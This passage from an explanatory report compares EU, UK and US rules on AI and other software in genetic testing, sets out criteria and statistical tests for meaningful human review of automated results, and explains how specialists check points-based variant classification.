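A company that sells health reports to consumers would probably not qualify for the in-house exemption, which is for institutions whose main purpose is to care for patients or promote public health.

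### The dates and the pending reform

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Software | High-risk under the AI Act? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI variant classifier sold to hospitals | Yes, as a class C diagnostic | 2 August 2028 |
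| AI variant classifier that a hospital builds and uses itself | Probably not | Not applicable |
| AI that prices life insurance from a polygenic score | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that writes consumer reports on disease risk | Probably, as a class C diagnostic | 2 August 2028 |
| Separate filter that only follows rules written by people | Probably not, because it isn't AI | Not applicable |

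The law firm summary *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026) says that a system for a listed use that is already on the market by the deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. For other software that changes often, the definition of a substantial modification is important. The Act excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment, so a routine database update would probably not count, but a newly trained model might.

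A new Article 2(13) of the AI Act also lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, for regulated products where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, so some duties could be reduced before they take effect.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would move medical devices and diagnostics from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to products in Section B. According to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the high-risk requirements would apply to diagnostics only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them.

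The European Parliament supported the same move in March 2026, during negotiations on the AI Act amendments, Medical Device Network reported. The Council opposed it and prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, so diagnostics remain in Section A. The device reform has reopened the question. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that overlap with the AI Act and to have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and can then negotiate with the Council, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană.

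If diagnostics move, the Commission could restore the substance of Article 14 through its new rules for manufacturers. The duties in Article 26 seem more at risk, since device law deals mainly with manufacturers and has few rules on how hospitals supervise products. The committee appears to have seen this problem, because it also wants rules on documentation and human oversight for health institutions that use high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

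### The US test for decision-support software

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
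- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

The last condition resembles parts of Article 14, but the EU requires makers of high-risk products to support human review, while a US maker that supports it well enough may avoid device regulation. The condition concerns how the maker designs and presents the software, so a product can qualify even if busy doctors rarely check its reasoning.

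Software that turns a sequencing machine's raw output into a list of variants fails the first condition, even if its method is clearly explained, because it analyses a signal from a diagnostic device. A program that takes one confirmed variant from a laboratory report and shows a doctor the relevant treatment guidelines could qualify.

It is less clear whether software that classifies variants counts as a medical device. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision-support software treats a single, clinically meaningful test result as medical information, but repeated or sequential measurements as a pattern. A file of several million variant calls seems closer to a pattern, so a program that searches it for the cause of a disease would probably still count as a device. Consumer software can't use the decision-support exemption because its recommendations don't go to a health professional.

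The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, makers had reason to list several options even when a doctor would consider only one. The revision didn't change the statutory bar on analysing diagnostic signals, so it does little for software that reads sequencing data.

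The guidance recommends that makers support independent review by describing the intended patients, the data the software needs, how the algorithm works and how they validated it. It also recommends that they point out missing or unusual data about the individual patient. A doctor could use this information to notice that a program had ignored a family history, but few doctors could use it to check whether a machine-learning model had correctly weighed the evidence on a rare variant.

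### The laboratory director's responsibility

Many US genetic tests have never gone through FDA review because a laboratory designs and performs them itself. The FDA long maintained that these laboratory-developed tests were devices but generally chose not to enforce the device rules. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over four years, arguing that inaccurate tests were harming patients. Laboratories objected that the cost would force them to withdraw useful tests, especially for rare diseases.

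On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The judge held that a device is a physical product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. He also noted that Congress had already created a separate system for regulating laboratories. The FDA did not appeal, and it withdrew the rule in September 2025.

The decision did not exempt the sequencing machines and software that companies sell to laboratories. Its effect on analysis software that a laboratory writes for its own test is less clear. The court's reasoning suggests that such software is part of the service, but the judge was not asked to rule on software by itself.

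The separate system is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). For complex tests such as genome sequencing, CLIA requires a director who is a physician or a scientist with a doctorate and has suitable further qualifications or experience. The director must employ enough competent staff and ensure that the methods give reliable results and that reports include the information needed to interpret them. The laboratory must also offer clients advice on what a result means for a particular patient. The director can delegate much of this work but remains responsible for it. A director may direct up to five laboratories and, since the end of 2024, has had to visit each one at least twice a year.

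Before a laboratory reports results from a test it developed, it must establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity. In practice, this evaluation has to include the software, since a sequencing test can't produce a result without it. The laboratory must then verify the accuracy of most genetic tests at least twice a year, for example by analysing samples whose results it already knows.

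These duties concern analytical validity, which is whether the test correctly detects the variants it is designed to detect. CLIA does not require proof of clinical validity, which is whether those variants are linked to the disease. A laboratory could therefore identify a variant correctly in every sample and still misinform patients about what it means. The director is supposed to prevent this through professional judgement, but no federal regulator has to review the evidence before the laboratory offers the test.

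### What each system leaves unsupervised

Once the EU rules apply, a hospital that buys an AI variant classifier will have to assign trained people to oversee it, and the maker will have to give them the tools to do so. US law has no direct counterpart to the EU's list of required tools. It relies more on the laboratory director, who is responsible for the whole test, whether the laboratory uses a neural network, a simple filter or a program written by its own staff. The AI Act probably doesn't cover simple filters or staff-written programs in many cases.

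The EU requires stronger evidence than the United States. Even a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software must meet the IVDR's general performance requirements, including those for clinical performance. An American laboratory can introduce a similar test without showing a federal regulator that the variants it reports cause disease.

Neither EU nor US law expressly requires anyone to re-examine the variants that software discards, or to look again at a patient whose result is negative. An EU hospital could do this as part of its duty to monitor theelevant software, and a US laboratory director could include it in quality checks. Either could, for instance, reanalyse a random sample of negative cases each month with a different program. This would take staff time and sometimes produce false alarms, so a laboratory under pressure has little reason to start unless an inspector or accreditation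 body asks for it.

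## What makes a human review meaningful, and how can that be tested?

A signature on a laboratory report shows that someone approved it, but not how carefully they reviewed the evidence. Regulators have tried to set out what a reviewer needs to take a meaningful part in a decision, but their criteria mostly concern the reviewer's position, such as when they see the case and what they can change. A laboratory has to measure for itself whether the reviewer notices mistakes.

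### The UK regulator's five criteria

UK law leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Both the general rules and *Automated individual decision-making*, the separate part for law enforcement, require anyone assessing a review to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their health. A reviewer may find the result hard to explain or challenge.

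The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, gives more detail. It expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
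- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A review comes too late if the clinical scientist first sees the report after the hospital has acted on it. Ability and authority overlap, but a reviewer can have one without the other. A trainee may have a working "reject" button but be told never to press it. The head of the laboratory may have full authority but no way to reopen a variant that the software has discarded. Reviewers also need training, because one who doesn't know which kinds of variant the software misses may read too much into a negative result.

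The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and considers occasional spot checks insufficient. If a laboratory reviews one report in 20, the other 19 have had no meaningful human involvement. Merely entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does designing the software, which happens long before any decision about a particular patient. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

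The criteria don't cover every automated step. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set isn't making its own decision. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A filter with a fixed frequency limit seems similar, unlike a neural network that scores variants.

The criteria may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that final guidance would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. No final version had appeared by mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have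 to take the code into account, but lawyers don't expect it to take effect before 2027.

### How other regulators define it

The EU's data protection authorities gave a shorter test in their 2018 guidelines. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement.

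*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), turns this test into dozens of practical questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority published the final version in July 2025, and its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI*, lists the same four topics.

The Dutch authority pays particular attention to facts that the software never had. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a manager can see that the worker had a dentist appointment. Similarly, a clinical scientist might phone the referring physician and learn that a parent listed as healthy has mild symptoms. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider such facts. The UK draft refers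 only to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which, read literally, would not require the scientist to make that call.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recognises that one person may not be able to master both a medical specialty and the workings of an algorithm. It suggests using a team, which in genetics could pair a clinical scientist with a bioinformatician. The authority cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

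Reviewers who have formal authority to overrule software may also be discouraged from using it. When Poland's public employment service introduced software to sort job seekers into categories, its handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct the software's categories because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely changed the categories.

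California's privacy regulator adopted its own definition of human involvement in 2025, in regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside these rules if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology in advance and usually let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny healthcare, but they will rarely affect a hospital's genetic reports because California's privacy law exempts most medical information that health privacy laws already protect.

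| | Authority | Knowledge | Information to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2018) | Can change the decision | Competent to change the decision | All relevant data |
| Dutch guidance (2025) | Can overrule the software without fear of punishment | Understands both the decision and the algorithm, alone or in a team | Also relevant facts the algorithm didn't use |
| California (2025) | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information |
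| UK draft (2026) | Can alter the decision | Understands the system's logic, limitations and risks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |

None of these texts sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The Dutch authority explains that no single time would suit every decision, which is reasonable, since a specialist may need a minute for a well-known variant and a day for a rare one. Without a set minimum, however, organisations have to judge for themselves whether their reviewers have enough time.

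### Organisations' accounts of their own reviews

Organisations often view their own checks favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey didn't test whether the checks worked.

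Many employers described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Records of who reviewed each case, when, and what they looked at can be decisive if a regulator investigates. The Dutch authority told the Belastingdienst, the country's tax administration, that it was concerned that people did not always play a meaningful part after software had selected cases, or that the administration could not yet prove that they had. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without warning or human involvement. Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the authority found computers had permanently deactivated some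 drivers with low customer ratings. Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that it would appeal. A dispute like this is much easier to settle with such records.

### False assumptions about oversight

A reviewer with training and authority can still be unable to supervise a system. In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS describes a dozen assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, and several of them apply directly to genetics.

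Software can hand unusual cases to a person only if someone has built in a way to recognise them. The software that shortlisted the *CHAMP1* variant, for example, had no way to detect that its reference database included too few people of East African ancestry. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level for each result and stop when they lack what they need. That would help with a poor-quality sample, but less with a gap in the reference data that nobody has noticed.

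An explanation may not help the reviewer find mistakes, because explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases. A coherent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For example, a specialist might read that the software called a variant benign because it is common in the population, and be persuaded without asking which population.

Organisations may also use a reviewer to make up for a weak product. The EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or unsuitable for the patient. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists didn't have enough time or understand the system well enough to challenge it with confidence.

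The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic difficulty in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge concluded that the person checking can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, not verify each step as it happens. This applies to variant calling, where nobody could repeat the software's work by hand, but less to variant classification, where a specialist can still look up the evidence for a single variant.

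The EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and what the researchers call "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected.

The UK criteria have no equivalent to the condition about intentions, though it can matter a great deal. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A laboratory that rewards its specialists only for fast reports could create the same problem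 without telling anyone to skip a check.

### The 2026 checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS followed its analysis with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess their arrangements, although the EDPS does not intend it as a formal test of legal compliance. It covers reviewers' daily work in more detail than the other texts do.

Each reviewer should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing. Those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions should have rest periods. Reviewers should also have the authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. In a laboratory, a specialist who sees the same odd result in three unrelated patients could then hold back all similar reports, instead of correcting only those three and releasing the rest.

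For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, and that the organisation have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. It also recommends planting errors in the workload to see whether reviewers find them, and occasionally asking reviewers to decide cases without the software. When the software changes, the organisation should reassess how it supervises it, since reviewers may have learned to look for faults that the new version doesn't have.

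Auditors should then examine a sample of the decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. Unlike the spot checks that the ICO rejects, this sampling is meant to show how well the system and its reviewers perform overall. It doesn't make a decision about an unsampled patient any less automated. Sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened, as the EDPS points out. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is lower, and ensuring that the sample represents different groups of people.

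In the checklist, the EDPS also says that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is unsuitable for use until someone has dealt with the underlying problem. It gives no figure for "frequent", and in genetics it isn't always obvious what counts as a correction. Specialists set aside most of the shortlisted variants in the 100,000 Genomes data, but the shortlist was meant to include variants that would turn out not to be diagnostic. The number of diagnostic variants that people had to find outside the shortlist is a better measure of how often the software needed correcting.

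### How long does each report get?

Suppose a laboratory's software produces 400 reports a day, and its two reviewers each work seven hours a day. Together the reviewers have 840 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per report, if they take no breaks and never discuss a case.

In that time a specialist could probably confirm that the report belongs to the right patient and that its conclusion matches the variant listed, but they couldn't read the scientific literature on an unfamiliar variant. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the two reviewers can review 84 reports a day, and the laboratory would need ten reviewers for all 400.

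An auditor would face similar limits. Checking a 10% sample of the day's logs, or 40 reports, at ten minutes each would take one person 400 minutes, almost a full working day. A laboratory that can't afford enough reviewers may also struggle to afford the audit that would reveal the shortage.

The laboratory could instead spend less time on routine reports and more on difficult ones. This is sensible if it can tell which reports are difficult. But if the software sorts the reports, any error it makes with high confidence will end up among those that get the least attention.

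### When does review make results worse?

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose the software gets four of the 400 reports wrong, an error rate of 1%. The reviewers correct two of the four, but they also wrongly change 1% of the 396 correct reports, which adds about four errors. The laboratory then sends out about six wrong reports instead of four, and its error rate rises to about 1.5%.

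To find the point at which review starts to help, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *w* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. The final error rate is the errors they miss plus the errors they add:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces the number of errors only if this is less than *e*. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides gives (1 − *e*)*w* < *ec*, and dividing by (1 − *e*) gives the break-even condition:

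*w* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

In the example, the limit is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.5%. The reviewers can wrongly change at most about one correct report in 200, but they were changing one in 100.

| Software's error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong changes must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% of correct results |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

The limit becomes much stricter as the software improves. If 0.1% of reports contain an error and reviewers correct half of those, they add more errors than they remove once they wrongly change more than about one in 2,000 correct reports. Reviewers who improved the results of an early version of the software could therefore make the results of a later version worse without changing how they work.

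The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If reviewers mostly catch missed cancer-risk variants, and their mistakes mostly lead to an unnecessary repeat test, the review may be worthwhile even though it increases total errors. In the example, the review would do more good than harm if the average error the reviewers corrected was more than about twice as harmful as the average error they added.

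### Why override rates mislead

The easiest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they override the software. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends this as a starting point for further investigation, and the EDPS includes override frequency among its suggested indicators. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases would be suspicious, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

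Suppose two pairs of reviewers each check the same 400 reports, four of which are wrong, and each pair changes six, an override rate of 1.5%. The first pair corrects two errors but spoils four correct results, leaving six errors. The second corrects all four errors and spoils two correct results, leaving two. A third pair that approved every report would correct nothing but would leave four errors, fewer than the first pair.

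The same difficulty arises with VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. To settle this, someone would have to find out how often the system was wrong and whether officers rejected its recommendations in those cases.

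To test human review, a laboratory needs a set of cases whose correct answers it already knows. A target for how many automated results reviewers override would make review worse, since they could meet it by changing correct results.

### What a planted-error test can prove

Airports have a well-established test of this kind. X-ray software inserts images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage at unpredictable intervals, then shows the screener whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls its version "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or results that the reviewer should reject.

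A genetics laboratory could take stored samples with confirmed diagnoses, change the software's classification from "pathogenic" to "benign" in some of their reports, and mix the reports into the ordinary workload. It would need a reliable way to stop the altered reports from reaching a patient's record.

Suppose the reviewers catch all 30 planted errors. It is tempting to conclude that they catch everything, but if they really missed 10% of such errors, they would still have about a 4% chance of finding all 30 (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). Statisticians usually rule out only those miss rates that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. For a perfect score on *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate that remains plausible is:

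1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

If the reviewers missed one of the 30, the upper limit would rise to about 15%. The figures also apply only to the people tested. If two reviewers each receive 30 planted errors and catch them all, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5% for the pair combined, but about 10% for each reviewer.

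Poor reviewing is much easier to expose. Reviewers who miss half of all errors have only about a 3% chance of catching all five planted errors in a test, so even a short test will usually reveal a serious problem. A longer test needn't take much time. Three planted errors a day would add less than 1% to a daily workload of 400 reports and would total 60 in 20 working days.

A test that uses planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch those kinds of errors. A specialist who catches 60 reports with the wrong patient's name, which is easy to spot, may still miss a misleading population frequency. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the software has made. Reviewers may also be unusually careful when they know a test is under way, so its timing should be unpredictable.

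The laboratory also can't use planted errors to measure how often reviewers wrongly change correct results, so it needs to test them on reports it knows are correct. In the example, where wrong changes must stay below about 0.5%, the reviewers would have to check about 600 correct reports without wrongly changing any to show with 95% confidence that they meet the limit. Few laboratories are likely to run a test that large at once, but they could build up the results over a year or pool them with other laboratories that use the same software.

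An altered report also does not test what happens to variants that the reviewer never sees. The Dutch authority suggests mixing some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select into the group that it selected. In newborn screening, specialists could receive a few results that the software had passed as clear, without knowing which ones they were. A laboratory could also add a known disease-causing variant to a test file before filtering and check whether it reaches the final report.

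How managers respond to the results affects whether the tests remain useful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The EDPS advises organisations to investigate why a failure occurred rather than look for someone to blame. If a specialist misses a planted error at the end of a 200-report day, workload is a more likely cause than carelessness.

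### Are two reviewers better than one?

A second reviewer can help considerably, depending on how the laboratory combines the two opinions. Suppose that each reviewer, as before, catches half of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct results, and that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Wrong reports out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 |
| One reviewer per report | 6 |
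| Two reviewers, either of whom can change the result | 9 |
| Two reviewers, who must both agree to a change | 3 |
| Two reviewers, with a third person who correctly settles every disagreement | 1 |

Letting either reviewer change the result corrects more of the software's errors but also lets through both reviewers' wrong changes. Requiring agreement prevents nearly all the wrong changes but corrects only one of the software's four errors. Having a third person settle disagreements works best, and there would be only about ten a day to settle. This supports the EDPS's recommendation of a formal procedure for disagreements. But double review halves the time available, so the laboratory's two reviewers would have just over one minute for each report and would probably catch fewer errors.

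The table also depends on the reviewers' mistakes being unrelated, which is unlikely if both look at the same screen. If the screen shows "benign" in green above a population frequency that is wrong for the patient's ancestry, it will mislead both of them. They agree, so the third person never sees the case. High agreement between reviewers can therefore mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake. Adding more reviewers won't help if the evidence they need isn't on the screen.

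The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which a second person checks the first person's decision, and parallel review, in which each decides without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review stops one reviewer from influencing the other, but the software's classification can still influence both unless the laboratory hides it until they have decided.

Even then, both reviewers may rely on the same incomplete data. A laboratory could give the second reviewer a different population database, or output from a program that works differently. A better-matched database, for example, would have given the second reviewer a reason to question the *CHAMP1* variant.

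## How does a laboratory specialist check an algorithm's reading of a variant?

Variant classification is easier to check than most automated steps in genetics, because published rules base each classification on separate pieces of evidence and give each piece a weight. A specialist who doubts the software's conclusion can find out which evidence it used, check that evidence and recalculate the result.

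The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology published the rules in 2015, and laboratories in many countries now use them. UK specialists can use the Association for Clinical Genomic Science's guidance on applying the American criteria (ACGS, 2024).

### Kinds of evidence and their strength

Ding Lab's *ACMG guideline*, an online summary of the 2015 rules, groups the evidence by kind and strength. The table gives some examples of evidence that points towards disease.

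| Kind of evidence | Example | Strength in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the gene | The variant stops the gene from making a working protein, and loss of that protein is a known cause of the disease | Very strong |
| Laboratory experiment | A well-established test shows that the variant does damage | Strong |
| New variant | The child has the variant, neither parent does, and tests confirm who the parents are | Strong |
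| Population data | The variant is absent from reference populations, or extremely rare | Moderate |
| Other gene copy | In a disease that needs two altered copies, the patient's other copy has a known pathogenic variant | Moderate |
| Family data | Relatives with the disease also carry the variant | Supporting |
| Computer prediction | Several programs predict that the variant is harmful | Supporting |
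| Symptoms | The patient's illness closely matches a disease with a single genetic cause | Supporting |

Other evidence counts against disease, such as a variant that is too common in healthy people to cause a rare disorder.

Computer predictions originally counted only as the weakest level of evidence. Researchers have since measured how well some programs separate disease-causing variants from harmless ones, and a high score from a well-tested program can now count as strong evidence. The strength of most criteria is no longer fixed, according to teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2025). This makes the rules more accurate when the specialist knows how good a program is, but misjudging the program now does more damage.

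### From points to a probability

Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8. Evidence against disease has negative points. A variant that totals 10 or more points is pathogenic, one with 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, one with 0 to 5 is uncertain, and one below 0 is likely benign or benign. The 2015 rules instead listed permitted combinations of evidence, such as one strong and one moderate item for "likely pathogenic", but in newer slides the Mayo Foundation (2026) encourages laboratories to add up points.

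The points come from a statistical model that Tavtigian and colleagues fitted to the rules in 2018. In the model, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease. Laner (2026), in a talk on the classification system, gives the multipliers as 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. For any total, the formula is:

odds multiplier = 350^(points/8)

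The model also needs a starting probability, which is the chance that the variant causes disease before anyone looks at the evidence. By convention this is 10%, so:

probability = (0.1 × odds multiplier) / (0.1 × odds multiplier + 0.9)

| Points | Odds multiplier | Probability that the variant causes disease | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.48 | 5% | Likely benign |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Uncertain |
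| 3 | 9 | 50% | Uncertain |
| 5 | 39 | 81% | Uncertain |
| 6 | 81 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

"Uncertain" therefore covers any chance from 10% to 81%. A patient who hears only that word can't tell where in that range their variant falls.

The specialist should also question the starting probability. If only 1% of variants like this one caused disease, as might be the case when a laboratory tests healthy people, 6 points would mean a probability of 45% instead of 90%. The specialist needs to know why the patient had the test before trusting the percentage.

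### The next version

The ACMG is preparing version 4.0 of the standards with three partners, including ClinGen, a US consortium of experts who assess genes and variants. The new version keeps the five classes and builds the points into the rules (ACMG, 2025). It also divides uncertain variants into high, middle and low tiers (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, *AI in variant analysis*, 2026).

Version 4 had not replaced the 2015 rules by the summer of 2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), a log of changes to the trial software, lists 14 July as the start of the third pilot. ClinGen warns users that the calculator is not for clinical use.

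In an earlier pilot, specialists who applied the same rules to the same evidence mostly agreed. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, gave experienced laboratories 30 variants with the supporting evidence. Each variant received about 26 classifications. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the classifications were in the same broad category (pathogenic, uncertain or benign). The worst result was for a deletion that should have been classified as likely pathogenic. Sixteen specialists classified it that way and 10 called it uncertain. Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary work, where specialists have to find the evidence themselves.

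One variant in the pilot reached 8 points on predictive data alone, without any experimental or patient data. All 25 specialists who classified it called it likely pathogenic, although 8% said they disagreed with the classification they had reached by following the rules. If a prediction like that is wrong, a specialist will find no other evidence in the file to contradict it.

### One variant, two conclusions

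Suppose a man has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Sequencing finds a missense variant, which swaps one building block of a protein for another, in a gene linked to the disease. A prediction program gives the variant a very high score, which the laboratory's software counts as strong evidence, worth 4 points. Several relatives with the disease carry the same variant, which the software counts as moderate evidence, worth 2 points. The total of 6 points corresponds to a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic, and it is labelled "likely pathogenic" in the draft report.

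The specialist then looks at how the program performs on this particular gene. Among variants whose effect is already known, a score this high turns out to be only about twice as common in disease-causing variants as in harmless ones. Strong evidence would need a ratio of nearly 19. The prediction therefore merits 1 point, and the total falls to 3:

odds multiplier = 350^(3/8) ≈ 9

probability = (0.1 × 9) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 50%

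The variant is now classified as uncertain. The man's own treatment may hardly change, because his doctors can see the disease on a heart scan. The change matters more for his healthy sister. If the variant were likely pathogenic, she could be tested for it, and a negative result might let her stop having regular heart scans. With an uncertain variant, a negative result can't reassure her because the family's disease may have another cause, so she should keep having the scans. The laboratory also has a reason to keep looking for another cause.

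If the specialist's correction is wrong, the sister may have years of unnecessary scans, and the family goes without an answer that the software had already found.

### What the specialist can check

Software applies some criteria far more reliably than others. Wilk and colleagues note that it can easily check whether a variant is absent from a reference population, but that whether the variant lies in a "mutational hot spot" depends on a vaguer definition. A specialist with limited time should probably start with the evidence that requires judgement and contributes the most points.

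Before any of this, the specialist checks the quality of the data, because an error in reading the DNA has no medical meaning. In *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, clinicians in London and Nashville reanalyzed the data of 40 patients. The software company had only the list of variants for the Nashville patients, so hospital staff examined the underlying DNA reads to judge whether a variant was plausible. A laboratory then confirmed the findings by Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time.

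Double counting is harder to spot. The formula multiplies the odds for each piece of evidence, which is correct only if the pieces are independent. Suppose two programs trained on much the same data each supply moderate evidence. Adding them gives 4 points and multiplies the odds by 18.7, but if the second program only repeats what the first one found, the odds should be multiplied by only 4.33. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, a review of the field, warns that predictions may be correlated. In the heart case, the software might also add points for a published report of a family with the variant, even though that family is the patient's own.

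Another laboratory's conclusion about a variant can cause the same problem, because it is usually based on evidence that the software has already counted. The Mayo Foundation's 2025 slides mark as discontinued the criterion that applies when a "reputable source" calls a variant benign, but automated classifiers may still include such conclusions. Illumina's *New in Emedgene V100.39.0* (2025), the release notes for a commercial analysis program, describes a new option to leave them out of the automatic calculation. A specialist who uses the program should find out how the laboratory has set this option.

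Judging whether a variant fits the patient's symptoms often takes medical knowledge that the referral form doesn't contain. *Balancing automation and expertise* (Madenidou, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with a connective tissue disease who had a pathogenic variant in the gene *CYBB*. The variant causes an immune deficiency associated with inflamed lymph nodes and repeated infections, but the man had a history of only the inflamed lymph nodes. A program that compares lists of symptoms can record a partial match, but a physician has to decide whether the missing symptom matters, and can ask the patient about it.

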